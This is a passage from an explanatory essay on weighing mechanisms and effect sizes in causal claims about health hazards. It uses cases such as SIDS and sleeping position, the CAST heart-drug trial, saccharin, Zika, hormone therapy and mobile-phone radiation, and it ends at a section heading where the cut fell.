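In 1944 Abramson, a pathologist in New York State, noticed that two-thirds of the babies thought to have suffocated had been lying face down, which was not how most babies slept at the time. Health officials began to warn parents against the position. The next year Woolley, a paediatrician, covered babies' faces with layers of blankets and measured the oxygen in the air they breathed. The oxygen fell only when he used a rubber sheet, and the babies moved if something obstructed their breathing. Woolley rejected the suffocation theory, which he also disliked because it made parents feel guilty,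 and the warnings soon stopped.

In his popular manual *Baby and Child Care*, Benjamin Spock recommended putting babies to sleep on their backs in the 1955 edition and on their fronts in the 1956 edition. He wrote in 1958 that a baby who vomits while lying on its back is more likely to choke, and that its head may become flat on one side. Other writers thought that lying face down would reduce wind or make breathing easier. Babies who sleep on their fronts do have rounder heads, but Gilbert and colleagues found no clear evidence that babies on their backs inhale more vomit.

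By 1970 two studies had compared babies who died of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS) with healthy babies. Together they gave an odds ratio of 2.93 for sleeping on the front rather than the back, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 7.47. The E-value is 5.3 for the odds ratio but only 1.6 for the lower end of the interval. These results were a good reason to do more research, though hardly proof. But nobody published another study of sleeping position until 1986, and some books kept recommending front sleeping until 1988.

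When the advice changed around 1990, fewer parents put their babies face down, and SIDS fell by 50–70% in many countries. Gilbert and colleagues consider this the strongest evidence that the position was harmful. They estimate 11,000 excess deaths in England and Wales between 1974 and 1991. The figure is crude because it assumes that, without the bad advice, the death rate would have been as low throughout those years as it was just after the British campaign.

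The pooled odds ratio for front sleeping also rose when the advice changed, from 2.95 in the earlier studies to 6.91 in the later ones. Gilbert and colleagues attribute this to a "healthy adopter" effect, in which parents who follow health advice tend to have babies at lower risk for other reasons. While experts recommended front sleeping, these low-risk babies slept face down, which hid some of the harm. After the advice changed, they slept on their backs, which made front sleeping look more dangerous than it was. Parents may also have become less willing to admit that they put their babies to sleep face down. After adjusting for the date of each study and how common front sleeping was, the researchers estimated the odds ratio at 4.9.

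The cause of these deaths is still uncertain. Doctors diagnose SIDS only when a death remains unexplained after an autopsy, a review of the baby's medical history and an investigation of the scene, as *Awareness Regarding an Infant's Sleep Environment and Safe Sleep Practices* notes. Babies sleep longer on their fronts, and Gilbert and colleagues think this is probably because the position weakens the body's control of breathing and circulation and makes babies harder to rouse. If so, Woolley's experiment could have been accurate and still misleading, because the babies at risk would be the few who didn't move. People took his evidence against one route to harm as evidence that the position was safe.

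Sleeping position is also only part of the explanation, since some babies who sleep on their backs die of SIDS and many who sleep in other positions survive. *Nonsupine Sleep Position Among US Infants* (Ding, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reports that a fifth of American mothers still don't put young babies to sleep on their backs. In the United States, 1,529 babies died of SIDS in 2022.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

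The blanket experiment tested a mechanism in a few babies. In the late 1980s, American cardiologists tested one on a much larger scale.

People who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Those who have many are more likely to die suddenly, usually because the heart's rhythm fails. Some drugs suppress the extra beats, so doctors expected the drugs to prevent deaths. According to Sensible Medicine's *Publication Bias and Therapeutic Fashion*, prescribing these drugs after a heart attack was accepted practice.

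The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) enrolled patients who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, and who had at least six extra heartbeats an hour but few or no symptoms. The researchers first gave each patient one or more of three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) and used a portable heart monitor to see whether the extra beats stopped. CAST's *Preliminary report* (1989) states that the drugs worked in 1,727 of 2,309 patients. The researchers randomly assigned only those 1,727 to a drug or a placebo, so the first step of the mechanism, stopping the extra beats, had already occurred in everyone they randomized.

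After an average of ten months, the researchers stopped giving encainide and flecainide because too many patients were dying:

| Outcome | Encainide or flecainide (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death from arrhythmia, or cardiac arrest survived | 33 | 9 | 3.6 | 1.7 to 8.5 |
| Death from any cause | 56 | 22 | 2.5 | 1.6 to 4.5 |

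Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The trial continued with moricizine as CAST-II, which also ended early, after an excess of deaths in the first two weeks of treatment.

The reasoning was that the drugs suppress the extra beats, the extra beats lead to sudden death, and so suppressing them should prevent it. The drugs did suppress the extra beats, but the beats may not have caused the deaths and might only be a sign of a badly damaged heart. If that were the only mistake, though, the drugs would have been useless rather than deadly. They must also have had some other, harmful effect, which the reasoning did not include.

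The final analysis of CAST described the mechanism of the extra deaths as unknown. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* (2025) attributes them to scars in the heart muscle and areas still short of blood, where the drugs may have turned a survivable problem into a fatal one. CAST is therefore also an example of a real hazard without an established mechanism. The researchers didn't need one to stop the trial, because they had randomised the patients, and confounding was a very unlikely explanation for a relative risk of 2.5.

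Doctors then extended the result by analogy. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review from May 2026, criticizes them for no longer using flecainide in patients with many other heart conditions, even though CAST had tested it only in people who had had heart attacks. The caution may well save lives, but it depends on the assumption that the drug acts the same way in a different kind of damaged heart.

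### Mechanisms that operate only in rats

A mechanism can also be real in one species and irrelevant to another, as with limonene. Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, is a better-known case.

In the 1970s researchers found that saccharin caused bladder tumours in rats, and in 1981 the US government put it on its list of suspected carcinogens. Later work suggested that the problem was the rats' urine. *Saccharin mechanistic data and risk assessment* describes a theory that a large dose of sodium saccharin combines with protein to form tiny toxic crystals, but only in salty, alkaline urine of a kind unique to male rats. The crystals injure the lining of the bladder, and its cells divide faster to repair the damage, which makes tumours more likely. According to OEHHA, California's environmental health agency, IARC decided in 1999 that the mechanism doesn't apply to people because their urine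 is too different, and moved saccharin to the category for substances it can't classify.

The US government removed saccharin from its own list the following year. Kenneth Olden, who directed the institute responsible, said listing it had been a "prudent, protective step" at the time. In the Los Angeles Times' *Saccharin Deleted From U.S. List of Carcinogens*, he also pointed out that people had used saccharin for decades without an increase in cancer rates.

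In 1997 the government's scientific advisers had voted 4–3 against delisting saccharin. In *Saccharin Should Not Have Been Delisted*, Michael Jacobson of the Center for Science in the Public Interest, an American consumer group, objected that saccharin had also caused cancer in other organs in animals, and that a National Cancer Institute study had found a correlation with bladder cancer in people. His first objection is reasonable in principle, because the urine mechanism can explain away only the bladder tumours, and any others would need a separate explanation.

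Red No. 3, a cherry-red dye used in sweets, cakes and some medicines, raised the same question, although the law made the answer irrelevant to the FDA's decision. In January 2025 the FDA (2025) announced that it was withdrawing permission to use the dye in food and in drugs that people swallow, because large doses had caused thyroid cancer in male rats. The dye raises their level of TSH, a hormone that stimulates the thyroid, and rats are much more sensitive to this than people are. Daily Intake's *FDA Announces Red No. 3 Authorizations to Be Revoked* (2025) notes that the dye did not cause cancer in female rats, mice, gerbils or dogs. The FDA said that this mechanism does not occur in humans and that the evidence did not support claims of danger to people.

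It banned the dye anyway because of the Delaney Clause, which Congress applied to colourings in 1960. The clause requires the FDA to treat a colouring as unsafe if it causes cancer "in man or animal", regardless of the dose, the size of the risk or the mechanism. In the 1980s the FDA tried to approve another colouring on the grounds that its cancer risk was trivial, but a federal court ruled in 1987 that Congress had meant the clause to be "extraordinarily rigid". The Federal Register (2025) order on Red No. 3 records that the FDA stopped the dye's use in cosmetics in 1990 because of the rat tumours but left the older approval for food in place. The agency acted on food only after CSPI and other groups petitioned it to apply the clause. Food manufacturers have until January 2027 to remove the dye, and drug manufacturers until January 2028.

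The ban is therefore not evidence that Red No. 3 harms people, though many shoppers must have taken it that way. The rule has some merit, because experts can be wrong when they decide that an animal mechanism doesn't matter, as IARC was with DEHP. Ignoring mechanisms avoids this mistake but leads to bans on some harmless substances. Food Safety Magazine's *FDA Revokes Authorizations for Certain Chemicals Used in Food Color Additives* reports that the FDA applied the rule again in November 2026, ending the use of methylene chloride, which causes cancer in laboratory animals, in the ink that marks fruit and vegetables.

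### Long chains and easy stories

Most proposed mechanisms have more steps than the one in CAST. For microplastics to cause heart attacks in the way researchers suspect, particles might have to pass from the gut into the blood, lodge in the walls of arteries, produce reactive molecules there, cause enough inflammation to weaken a plaque, and make the plaque rupture. If these five steps are independent and each is 80% likely at ordinary doses, the probability that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

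| Number of steps | Each step 95% likely | Each step 90% likely | Each step 80% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 73% | 51% |
| 5 | 77% | 59% | 33% |
| 10 | 60% | 35% | 11% |

This is easy to overlook because a detailed story usually sounds more convincing than a vague one, even though each added step can only make it less probable. If the steps tend to be true together, the chain is more likely than the table shows, but never more likely than its least likely step.

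If there is a 30% chance that some other, unknown process in the body cancels out the harm, the figure falls further, from 33% to 23%. In CAST, an unknown effect of the drugs more than cancelled out the intended one.

The 33% is the probability that this particular route leads to harm. Microplastics might cause heart attacks in some other way, so doubts about this route are a poor reason to think they are safe. When a proposed mechanism has many steps, it is usually best to measure the exposure and the final outcome directly, as CAST did.

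Another weakness is that people often think of the mechanism after seeing the data. In the 1950s and 1960s, writers on child care could explain why either sleeping position was dangerous. A baby on its back might choke on vomit, and a baby on its front might suffocate. They would have had a mechanism whichever position turned out to be worse in the data, so having one was almost no evidence that a position was dangerous.

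A mechanism proposed beforehand is worth more, but perhaps not much more if it predicts only the direction of an association. *Against Caring About Subtle Poisons*, a sceptical essay on this kind of research, borrows an argument from the psychologist Paul Meehl. In a large enough dataset, almost everything is correlated with almost everything else, at least slightly. If half the correlations are positive, a theory that predicts a positive one has a 50% chance of being right by luck, so success can at most double the odds that the theory is true. A prediction of the size of the effect, the organ affected or how long illness takes to appear would be much harder to get right by luck.

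Researchers could test how easily experts invent mechanisms by asking them to explain a set of associations, half of them with the direction reversed. If the experts explained the reversed associations as fluently as the real ones, a fluent explanation from them would be little reason to believe that an association is real.

### How often mechanisms predict correctly in drug trials

The same essay points out that nobody really knows what share of alarming results from animals or petri dishes holds true in people, because researchers can seldom run the experiment on people. Drug development is the main exception. Companies normally have a theory of how a drug will work, backed by laboratory evidence, before they test it in patients.

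*Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* (2019) puts the share of drug candidates in early trials that eventually win approval at 5–10%, "despite strong vetting for disease activity". Not all of these failures show that the mechanism was wrong. *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales* (2026) attributes about half of failures to lack of efficacy and about a quarter to lack of safety. So if 10 of 100 drugs win approval, about 45 fail because they don't work well enough. Of the roughly 55 drugs that either won approval or failed for lack of efficacy, fewer than one in five worked.

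Some kinds of evidence about mechanisms are better than others. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, examined whether human genetic evidence predicts which drugs succeed. Most drugs act on a particular protein, and people inherit different versions of the gene for it. If a disease is more common in people with certain versions, that suggests the protein affects the disease in people. For example, variants near the gene for the protein that statins block are associated with cholesterol levels.

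The researchers took 29,476 pairings of a drug target with a disease from a commercial database and checked them against 81,939 known links between genes and traits. About 7% of the pairings had genetic support, and these were 2.6 times as likely as the rest to get from the first trials in people to the market. If about 10% of all drugs succeed, then roughly 23% of those with genetic support would succeed, compared with 9% of those without it. (The odds of success would be about three times as high.) The advantage was greatest in the later trials, which test whether a drug works, as one would expect if the genes were evidence about the mechanism.

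The ratio was higher, at 3.7, when the evidence came from a database of mostly rare inherited diseases, where it is usually clearer which gene is responsible. But the size of the gene's effect on the disease made little difference to the ratio. One reason is that a common variant may alter a protein only slightly, while a drug can block it almost completely. So a tiny genetic effect, if real, can point to a protein that matters a great deal.

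These results have limits. Researchers discovered most of the genetic links after the drug programmes had begun, and *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* cautions that similar earlier estimates may not show how much a company would gain by using genetic evidence to choose targets. *Refining the impact* used proprietary data, so its results are hard to check, though *ct-validation* (2026) has since provided open software for this kind of analysis and used it to replicate the benchmark. Most genetic links don't lead to a drug. Of 645 genes newly linked to type 2 diabetes since 2020, only two were the targets of drugs already on the market for the disease.

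Some of this applies to suspected hazards. Drug companies employ good scientists and lose a lot of money when they are wrong, yet drugs based on their proposed mechanisms usually fail to produce the expected benefit in patients. There is little reason to think that people who predict harm from studies of cells and mice predict effects in people much more accurately. The genetic results suggest that evidence from living people deserves extra weight, but that even good evidence of this kind may improve the odds by a factor of only about three, which is useful but far from conclusive.

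The 10% success rate for drugs does not apply to suspected hazards. A drug has to improve one disease by enough to matter, without doing too much damage elsewhere. A hazard only has to damage something, and there are many more ways to damage a body than to repair one. But drug companies give patients doses large enough to have an effect, while people may be exposed to a pollutant in amounts too small to do anything.

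The safety failures suggest the opposite problem, that a drug can cause harm nobody predicted. By the same rough arithmetic, more than 20 of every 100 drugs that enter trials fail because they are not safe enough. Their makers had already tested them on animals and probably would not have continued if they had foreseen the harm.

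## Weighing effect size and mechanism together

A large effect can make up for a missing mechanism, and a good mechanism can make a modest effect believable. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, shows how to trade one against the other:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The prior odds are the prior probability expressed as odds, so 1% is 1:99 and 20% is 1:4. The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, which are the odds that the claim is true given the data.

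Mechanism mainly sets the prior odds, and effect size mainly sets the Bayes factor.

### An invented example

Suppose researchers use one method to study many exposures, with so many people that chance hardly matters, but bias and confounding still distort the results. Among exposures with no effect, the logarithm of the observed relative risk follows a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.3, so 95% of the relative risks are between about 0.56 and 1.8. Other exposures have real effects, harmful or protective, and the logarithms of their true relative risks have a standard deviation of 0.8. The same distortion raises the standard deviation of their observed values to √(0.8² + 0.3²), or about 0.854.

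The Bayes factor for an observed relative risk is the height of the wide curve at that point divided by the height of the narrow one. If x is the logarithm of the relative risk, this is

Bayes factor = (0.3 / 0.854) × exp(x²/2 × (1/0.3² − 1/0.854²))

| Observed relative risk | Bayes factor | Probability of a real effect, from prior odds of 1:99 | Probability of a real effect, from prior odds of 1:4 |
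|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.4% | 9% |
| 2 | 3.6 | 4% | 48% |
| 3 | 125 | 56% | 97% |

A relative risk of 1.2 is slight evidence against a real effect here, because harmless exposures produce results this close to 1 more often than real causes do. A relative risk of about 1.6 is evidence neither for nor against one. At a relative risk of 3, someone who started with a good mechanism and odds of 1:4 that the effect was real can be nearly sure it is, while someone who started at 1:99 should still be almost undecided.

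These answers depend heavily on the two spreads:

| Spread of bias | Spread of real effects | Bayes factor for 1.2 | Bayes factor for 3 | Probability after a 3, from 1:99 | Probability after a 3, from 1:4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 125 | 56% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 3 | 3% | 43% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 20 | 17% | 83% |

Raising the spread of bias from 0.3 to 0.5 cuts the Bayes factor for a relative risk of 3 from 125 to 3. The Bayes factor also depends on the shape of the bias distribution. A bell curve makes very large errors almost impossible, so a relative risk of 5 would have an implausibly high Bayes factor of more than 100,000. If one study in a hundred went badly wrong, with a bias spread of 1 instead of 0.3, that Bayes factor would drop to about 70.

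Like negative controls, comparisons of observational studies with randomised trials can measure the spread of bias. *Evaluating agreement between individual nutrition randomised controlled trials and cohort studies* (Stadelmaier, Bantle and colleagues, 2025) matched trials with cohort studies of nearly the same question. In the 54 pairs with yes-or-no outcomes, the relative risks agreed on average. The logarithm of the ratio between them had a standard deviation of about 0.22, so the invented 0.3 is roughly right for cohort studies of diet.

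Although the trials and cohort studies agreed on average, they pointed in the same direction in only 32 of the 54 pairs. Random pairing would have produced about as many matches, because 38 of the trials and 40 of the cohort studies found a relative risk below 1. Most of the effects were small, and a small effect in a cohort study was apparently a poor guide even to the direction of the trial's result.

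More studies help only if their errors differ. Three studies that all found a relative risk of 2 would give a Bayes factor of about 440 if their biases were independent, but it would stay at 3.6 if they all had the same bias, even after a hundred more such studies.

### Where priors come from

The writer Gwern Branwen argues for low priors in *Against Caring About Subtle Poisons*. Branwen puts the chance that a new causal claim from epidemiology or nutrition research is roughly right at "less than 50%. Much less." Many published results disappear when other researchers repeat the work, and those that survive usually shrink. A result that does hold up may still concern mice, or yeast in a dish of concentrated poison, or a correlation in which the causation runs the other way. If half of all results held up and a fifth of those applied to people, only 10% of the claims would be right. (These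 two fractions are invented, since nobody knows the real ones.)

Branwen thinks there are probably many subtle poisons, and that removing them all might add years to people's lives, but that current methods are too poor to pick them out. Epidemiologists have already found the big dangers, such as smoking and dirty water, so the effects still to be found are mostly small and hard to tell from bias. The epidemiologist Philip Cole made a similar point about hypotheses in general. People could propose an unlimited number of them, and he thought "nearly all of them wrong" (quoted in Burstyn, Yang and Schnatter, 2014, *Effects of Non-Differential Exposure Misclassification on False Conclusions in Hypothesis-Generating Studies*).

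A figure like 10% describes published claims, so it already reflects the study behind the headline. Someone who starts from 10% and then multiplies by that study's Bayes factor counts the study twice.

The best reply to Branwen is that poor methods also hide real hazards. *Epidemiology, Public Health, and the Rhetoric of False Positives* (Blair, Saracci and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a workplace hazard that raises the risk of lung cancer by 50% and to which a fifth of the workers are exposed. If researchers classify 80% of the exposed and 80% of the unexposed correctly, half of the workers they count as exposed were not exposed, and the measured increase in risk falls from 50% to about 20%.

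The same errors would turn a true relative risk of 3 into 1.8, which in the invented example would cut the Bayes factor from 125 to about 2. A weak association is therefore poor evidence of safety when researchers have measured the exposure badly, as they usually have with pollutants and diet.

In the European Environment Agency's *Lessons from health hazards* (2013), Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner looked for false alarms among 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation. About a third turned out to be real risks, and another third were still undecided. Only four were confirmed false alarms, including saccharin and the American swine flu campaign of 1976.

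This is good evidence that critics are too quick to call a suspicion a false alarm, but it doesn't show that most suspicions are right. Hansen and Tickner counted a suspicion as a false alarm only if a government had acted on it and scientists later became confident there was no danger. That excludes the coffee scare, because nobody regulated coffee. Blair and colleagues point out that later studies soon corrected the claim about coffee, along with claims that DDT and abortion cause breast cancer. Those corrections are a credit to epidemiology, but they also support Branwen's advice not to trust a first report.

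Lead is the best reason not to ignore the whole subject. According to *Lead Poisoning*, a 2024 review, Americans' exposure has fallen by more than 95% since the 1970s, and it took forty years of studies to establish the harm from chronic low-level exposure. A low prior seems right for a single surprising study with no independent evidence of a mechanism. It was also reasonable at first for low-level lead, but it would have been a mistake not to revise it as evidence accumulated.

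### Effects too large for their cause

The argument for the Russo–Williamson thesis included the premise that a mechanism must be able to explain the size of an effect. *Large Effects Can’t Prove Small Causes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, turns this into a quick test. If the proposed cause couldn't produce an effect anywhere near as large as the one observed, the evidence probably has another explanation.

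In one of the post's examples, 163 people in South Korea who had recovered from COVID-19 tested positive again in the spring of 2020. Many people feared that these patients had caught it twice, but that would have required recovered patients to catch the virus at about 2,000 times the rate of everyone else. Even if the illness left no immunity, their rate should have been roughly the same as other people's, or a few times higher if they lived among infected people.

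Patients tested positive again because the tests detect the virus's genetic material, which can remain in the body after the virus is dead. South Korea's Central Clinical Committee had settled on this explanation by May, according to *South Korea's COVID-19 Infection Status* (Kang, 2020). Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2021) later studied 295 of these patients in *Viral Shedding among Re-Positive Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus-2 Positive Individuals*. They tried to grow the virus from 108 of them and failed every time. They found three infections among 836 close contacts, and all three people had antibodies from an earlier infection. The government stopped isolating patients who tested positive again.

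Bayes' rule explains why the test works. Suppose the only plausible mechanism could raise the risk of a disease by 5%, and a study with a bias spread of 0.3 finds a relative risk of 3. That result would be almost as unlikely with the mechanism operating as without it, so the Bayes factor is only about 1.8 instead of 125.

People often defend a doubtful claim by making it smaller. Chinese phone companies lost 21 million contracts between November 2019 and February 2020, and some people took this as a sign of hidden COVID-19 deaths. One of them conceded that perhaps only a tenth of the lost contracts belonged to people who had died. But if something else could account for 19 million cancellations, it could probably account for all 21 million. Most likely, people cancelled second phones. The argument would be stronger if someone had counted the cancelled second phones precisely and found 2 million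 cancellations left over.

The test depends on an accurate estimate of what the cause can do. Reinfection became a real concern later in the pandemic as new variants spread, and Kim and colleagues warned that health officials should keep watching for it. Joseph Berkson underestimated the effects of smoking when he found it incredible that cigarettes could cause so many diseases. The test also can't be used when nobody knows the mechanism, as with the Welsh nickel refiners, because there is no predicted effect size to compare with the result. It can show only that a piece of evidence is worthless, not that the cause has no effect. The post's author adds that someone can reject one surprising result on these grounds, but not a whole series.

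A mechanism can also predict a larger effect than the data show. Checking for this is useful when almost everyone is exposed, as with mobile phones.

### E-Synthesis

De Pretis, Landes and Osimani (2019), in *E-Synthesis*, tried to turn this kind of reasoning into a working system for drug side effects. E-Synthesis is a network of linked probabilities. At the top is the claim that a drug causes a particular harm. Below it are six indicators adapted from Hill's viewpoints:

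- changing the drug changes how often the harm occurs, as a randomised trial can show
- the drug and the harm go together statistically
- larger doses go with more harm
- the harm rises steeply with the dose
- a mechanism leads from the drug to the harm
- the drug comes before the harm

Each study raises or lowers the probability of one or more indicators, and the indicators raise or lower the probability of the claim. A study counts for more if it is large, long and well controlled. The network also includes the probability that a side effect was hidden because of drug company funding.

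De Pretis and colleagues tried it on the disputed idea that paracetamol causes asthma, starting from a prior of 1%. They considered two possible mechanisms. The by-product that damages the liver in an overdose may also inflame the airways, and the drug may leave the lungs less protected by using up glutathione. Laboratory evidence for both raised the probability to only 2%. Eleven studies of patients then raised it to 72%. With a prior of 0.1%, the final probability was 20%.

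Evidence of a mechanism had so little effect because De Pretis and colleagues assumed that even a harmless drug would have a possible route to the harm half the time. A drug that causes the harm must have such a route, so proving that one exists can no more than double the odds that the drug is harmful. Proving that none exists would reduce the probability to zero. If only one harmless drug in twenty had such a route, finding one would multiply the odds by 20.

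The network handles repetition sensibly. Once the association between paracetamol and asthma was nearly certain, three more studies of it raised the probability only from 64.0% to 64.5%. But the trial run dealt badly with effect size because it recorded only whether each study had found an effect, so a relative risk of 1.3 would have counted as much as one of 13.

De Pretis and colleagues say they picked the studies and many of the numbers to show how the system works, so the 72% is not a serious estimate. De Pretis and Osimani (2019) explain in *New Insights in Computational Methods for Pharmacovigilance* that even with a serious estimate, a regulator deciding what to do would still have to weigh how bad the harm is against how much good the drug does.

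### Four combinations

| | Known or well-supported mechanism | No known mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Strong effect | Zika virus and microcephaly: real | Nickel refining and cancer: real |
| Weak effect | Hormone therapy and protection from heart disease: a trial found harm | Paracetamol in pregnancy and autism: probably not causal |

Other cases fit the pattern less neatly. Fine particles have a weak effect on death rates and a plausible mechanism, and the hazard is real. The 2019 study of silicone implants found a strong link between the implants and some connective-tissue diseases, but the link is probably false. Zika and hormone therapy deserve more detail because people had evidence from both effect size and mechanism in each case, yet they were right about Zika and wrong about hormone therapy.

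### Zika and microcephaly

Mosquitoes spread the Zika virus, which usually causes a mild illness. In late 2015, after an outbreak in northeast Brazil, doctors there saw an unusually high number of babies with microcephaly, an abnormally small head that often means the brain has not developed properly. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 1 February 2016.

There was reason to suspect Zika because rubella and cytomegalovirus infections in pregnancy were already established causes of microcephaly, as the systematic review *Zika Virus Infection as a Cause of Congenital Brain Abnormalities* notes. But *Congenital Zika syndrome and neuroimaging findings* points out that nobody had shown that any flavivirus, the family Zika belongs to, caused birth defects in people, and that earlier Zika outbreaks had produced no reports of harm to pregnancies. Prior odds of about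 1:4 that Zika caused microcephaly would have been reasonable.

At first the main evidence was that outbreaks of Zika and microcephaly had happened in the same places a few months apart. In March 2016, Frank, Faber and Stark warned in *Causal or not* that this didn't show that the infected mothers were the ones with affected babies. But better evidence was arriving quickly. Mlakar and colleagues had found the virus in the brain of an affected fetus, and Tang and colleagues had shown that it infects and kills the cells that the brain grows from. A study of an earlier outbreak in French Polynesia estimated that infection early in pregnancy multiplied the risk of microcephaly by about 53.

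On 13 April, the American public health agency concluded that Zika was a cause of birth defects (CDC, 2016). *Zika Virus and Birth Defects* (Rasmussen, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) explained the reasoning, which relied on the timing of the infections in pregnancy, a rare and distinctive pattern of brain damage, and biological evidence. NEJM Journal Watch reports that the link met seven of Hill's nine viewpoints, although nobody had yet reproduced the damage in an animal.

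Later studies supported the conclusion, but the size of the effect depended on whether researchers tested the baby or the mother. Counotte, Meili and colleagues (2019), in *Zika virus infection as a cause of congenital brain abnormalities*, pooled the case-control studies. The odds ratio was 37.4 (95% confidence interval 11.0 to 127.1) for infection in the baby and 3.8 (1.7 to 8.7) for infection in the mother. One likely reason for the difference is that a mother's infection doesn't always reach the fetus. Another is that antibody tests can confuse Zika with related viruses, which would make the measured effect smaller.

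*The association between Zika virus infection and microcephaly in Brazil 2015–2017* used national records of several million pregnancies to test other explanations, including other infections and vaccination, and found no evidence for any of them. It estimated a relative risk of 16.8 for infection in the first six months of pregnancy, but the absolute risk among infected women was only about 41 in 10,000.

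The same review gives reason for caution about large effects. Zika can also lead to Guillain–Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis. Studies that compared these patients with other hospital patients gave an odds ratio of 55.8, but studies that compared them with neighbours or household members gave 2.0. Counotte and colleagues still think the virus is a cause, but suspect the hospital comparisons were biased.

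### Hormone therapy and heart disease

Hormone therapy relieves hot flushes and other menopausal symptoms. By the 1990s many doctors also believed it prevented heart disease. Women have much less heart disease than men until around the menopause, when their oestrogen falls. In 1995 a randomised trial called PEPI showed that oestrogen improved women's cholesterol, whether or not they also took a progestin, a synthetic hormone that protects the womb from cancer.

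The observational studies agreed. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* describes a 1998 meta-analysis in which women on oestrogen alone had 0.70 times the heart disease risk of women who took no hormones (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.75). For women on oestrogen with a progestin, the figure was 0.66.

That narrow interval accounts only for chance. The E-value for 0.70 is 2.2, and women who took hormones tended to be richer, healthier and more likely to see a doctor. Under the assumptions of the invented example, a relative risk of 0.70 has a Bayes factor of about 0.65. A doctor who thought protection was 80% likely because of the cholesterol results should therefore have lowered that estimate to about 72%. Many studies had found the same thing, but they probably shared the same bias.

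The Women's Health Initiative, an American trial, randomly assigned 16,608 women to oestrogen plus a progestin or to a placebo. The researchers stopped it in 2002, after about five years, because of an increase in breast cancer. The women on hormones also had 1.29 times the rate of heart disease (confidence interval 1.02 to 1.63) and 1.41 times the rate of strokes. A ratio of 1.29 would be weak evidence in an observational study, but randomisation makes confounding an unlikely explanation, and the interval excludes a 30% reduction.

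The cholesterol mechanism was real but incomplete, much like the one behind the heart-rhythm drugs in CAST. The hormones also made dangerous blood clots more common, and that harm may have outweighed any benefit from better cholesterol.

A second trial tested oestrogen alone in 10,739 women who had had hysterectomies. According to *Impact of Cyclooxygenase Inhibitors in the Women's Health Initiative Hormone Trials*, it ended early because oestrogen increased strokes and showed no sign of protecting the heart. The trial also found no significant increase in heart disease, so the harm to the heart in the first trial may have come from the progestin.

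Researchers still disagree about how hormones affect younger women. Most of the women in the trials started hormones long after the menopause. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk*, a review from June 2026, says that women who start earlier may have a different balance of risks. *Cardiovascular health and the menopausal woman* goes further and argues that oestrogen protects the hearts of women in their fifties. That claim relies on subgroups of the trial, which are weaker evidence than the trial as a whole. If it is right, the observational studies were partly correct about women who started treatment near the menopause, and doctors were wrong to extend the result to older women. Settling the question would take a trial of women who have just reached the menopause, and it would have to be large and long enough to count heart attacks.

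## Mobile phones and brain cancer

Handheld mobile phones went on sale in the 1980s, and people soon asked whether holding a radio transmitter against the head could cause a brain tumour. Governments are still investigating the question, and in September 2026 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, opened an inquiry into phone radiation. According to IFLScience's *As RFK Jr. Opens Inquiry On Disputed Health Effects Of Cellphone Radiation* (2026), the administration wants to "identify gaps in our knowledge".

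Most of the research concerns glioma, a usually malignant tumour of the brain's supporting cells. Glioma is rare, with roughly 6 new cases per 100,000 people a year. Researchers have focused on the head because a phone's radio field weakens quickly with distance, so a phone held to the ear exposes the head far more than the rest of the body.

### The energy of a photon

Radio waves are electromagnetic radiation, like light and X-rays, and all such radiation comes in packets called photons. An X-ray photon has enough energy to knock an electron out of a molecule, which is called ionising it, and this can damage DNA. A photon's energy is its frequency multiplied by Planck's constant. Many phones have used frequencies around 900 MHz, or 9 × 10⁸ cycles a second, which gives

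4.14 × 10⁻¹⁵ × 9 × 10⁸ = 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ electronvolts

A photon emitted by a mobile phone has an energy of about 4 millionths of an electronvolt. Ionising a molecule takes roughly 10 electronvolts, so the photon is too weak by a factor of nearly three million. A more powerful phone emits more photons, but each still has the same energy. Molecules at body temperature jostle one another with energies about 7,000 times that of the photon.

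This is a good argument that phones don't damage DNA directly. It doesn't show that they can't cause cancer, because many carcinogens don't ionise anything. Alcohol, asbestos and the hepatitis B virus all cause cancer in other ways. Ionisation isn't even the right threshold for radiation. The ultraviolet photons that cause skin cancer have about 4 electronvolts, too little to ionise most molecules but enough to alter the bonds in DNA. (They still have about a million times the energy of a phone's photons.)

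Heating is the only well-established effect of radio waves on the body. International guidelines limit the power a phone may deposit in any small part of the head to 2 watts per kilogram. The brain produces about 14 watts of heat per kilogram, so a phone at the limit adds about a seventh, and the blood carries heat away. *Mobile phone use and brain tumour risk* (Feychting, Schüz and colleagues, 2024) describes heating below the guideline levels as within the body's normal variation.

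Other routes are possible in principle, and IARC's experts considered several, including genetic damage, oxidative stress and effects on the immune system. *Health risks of radiofrequency electromagnetic fields, and the World Health Organization's programme* (Elwood and Karipidis, 2026) summarises the result as some weak evidence for several effects but no strong or consistent evidence of any mechanism for cancer. A later analysis combined 225 studies of genetic damage in mammalian cells and found that larger doses did not produce more damage. Effects also tended to be smaller in better studies, as one would expect if poor methods were producing the positive results.

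A recent review commissioned by the World Health Organization (WHO) found no effect on oxidative stress, but its authors had very low confidence in that finding because the studies were poor. Nobody has found a mechanism, but the research on oxidative stress, one of the main candidates, is too weak to rule it out. The prior probability that phones cause brain cancer should therefore be low, perhaps the 1% used in the previous section's invented example, but not zero.

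### INTERPHONE

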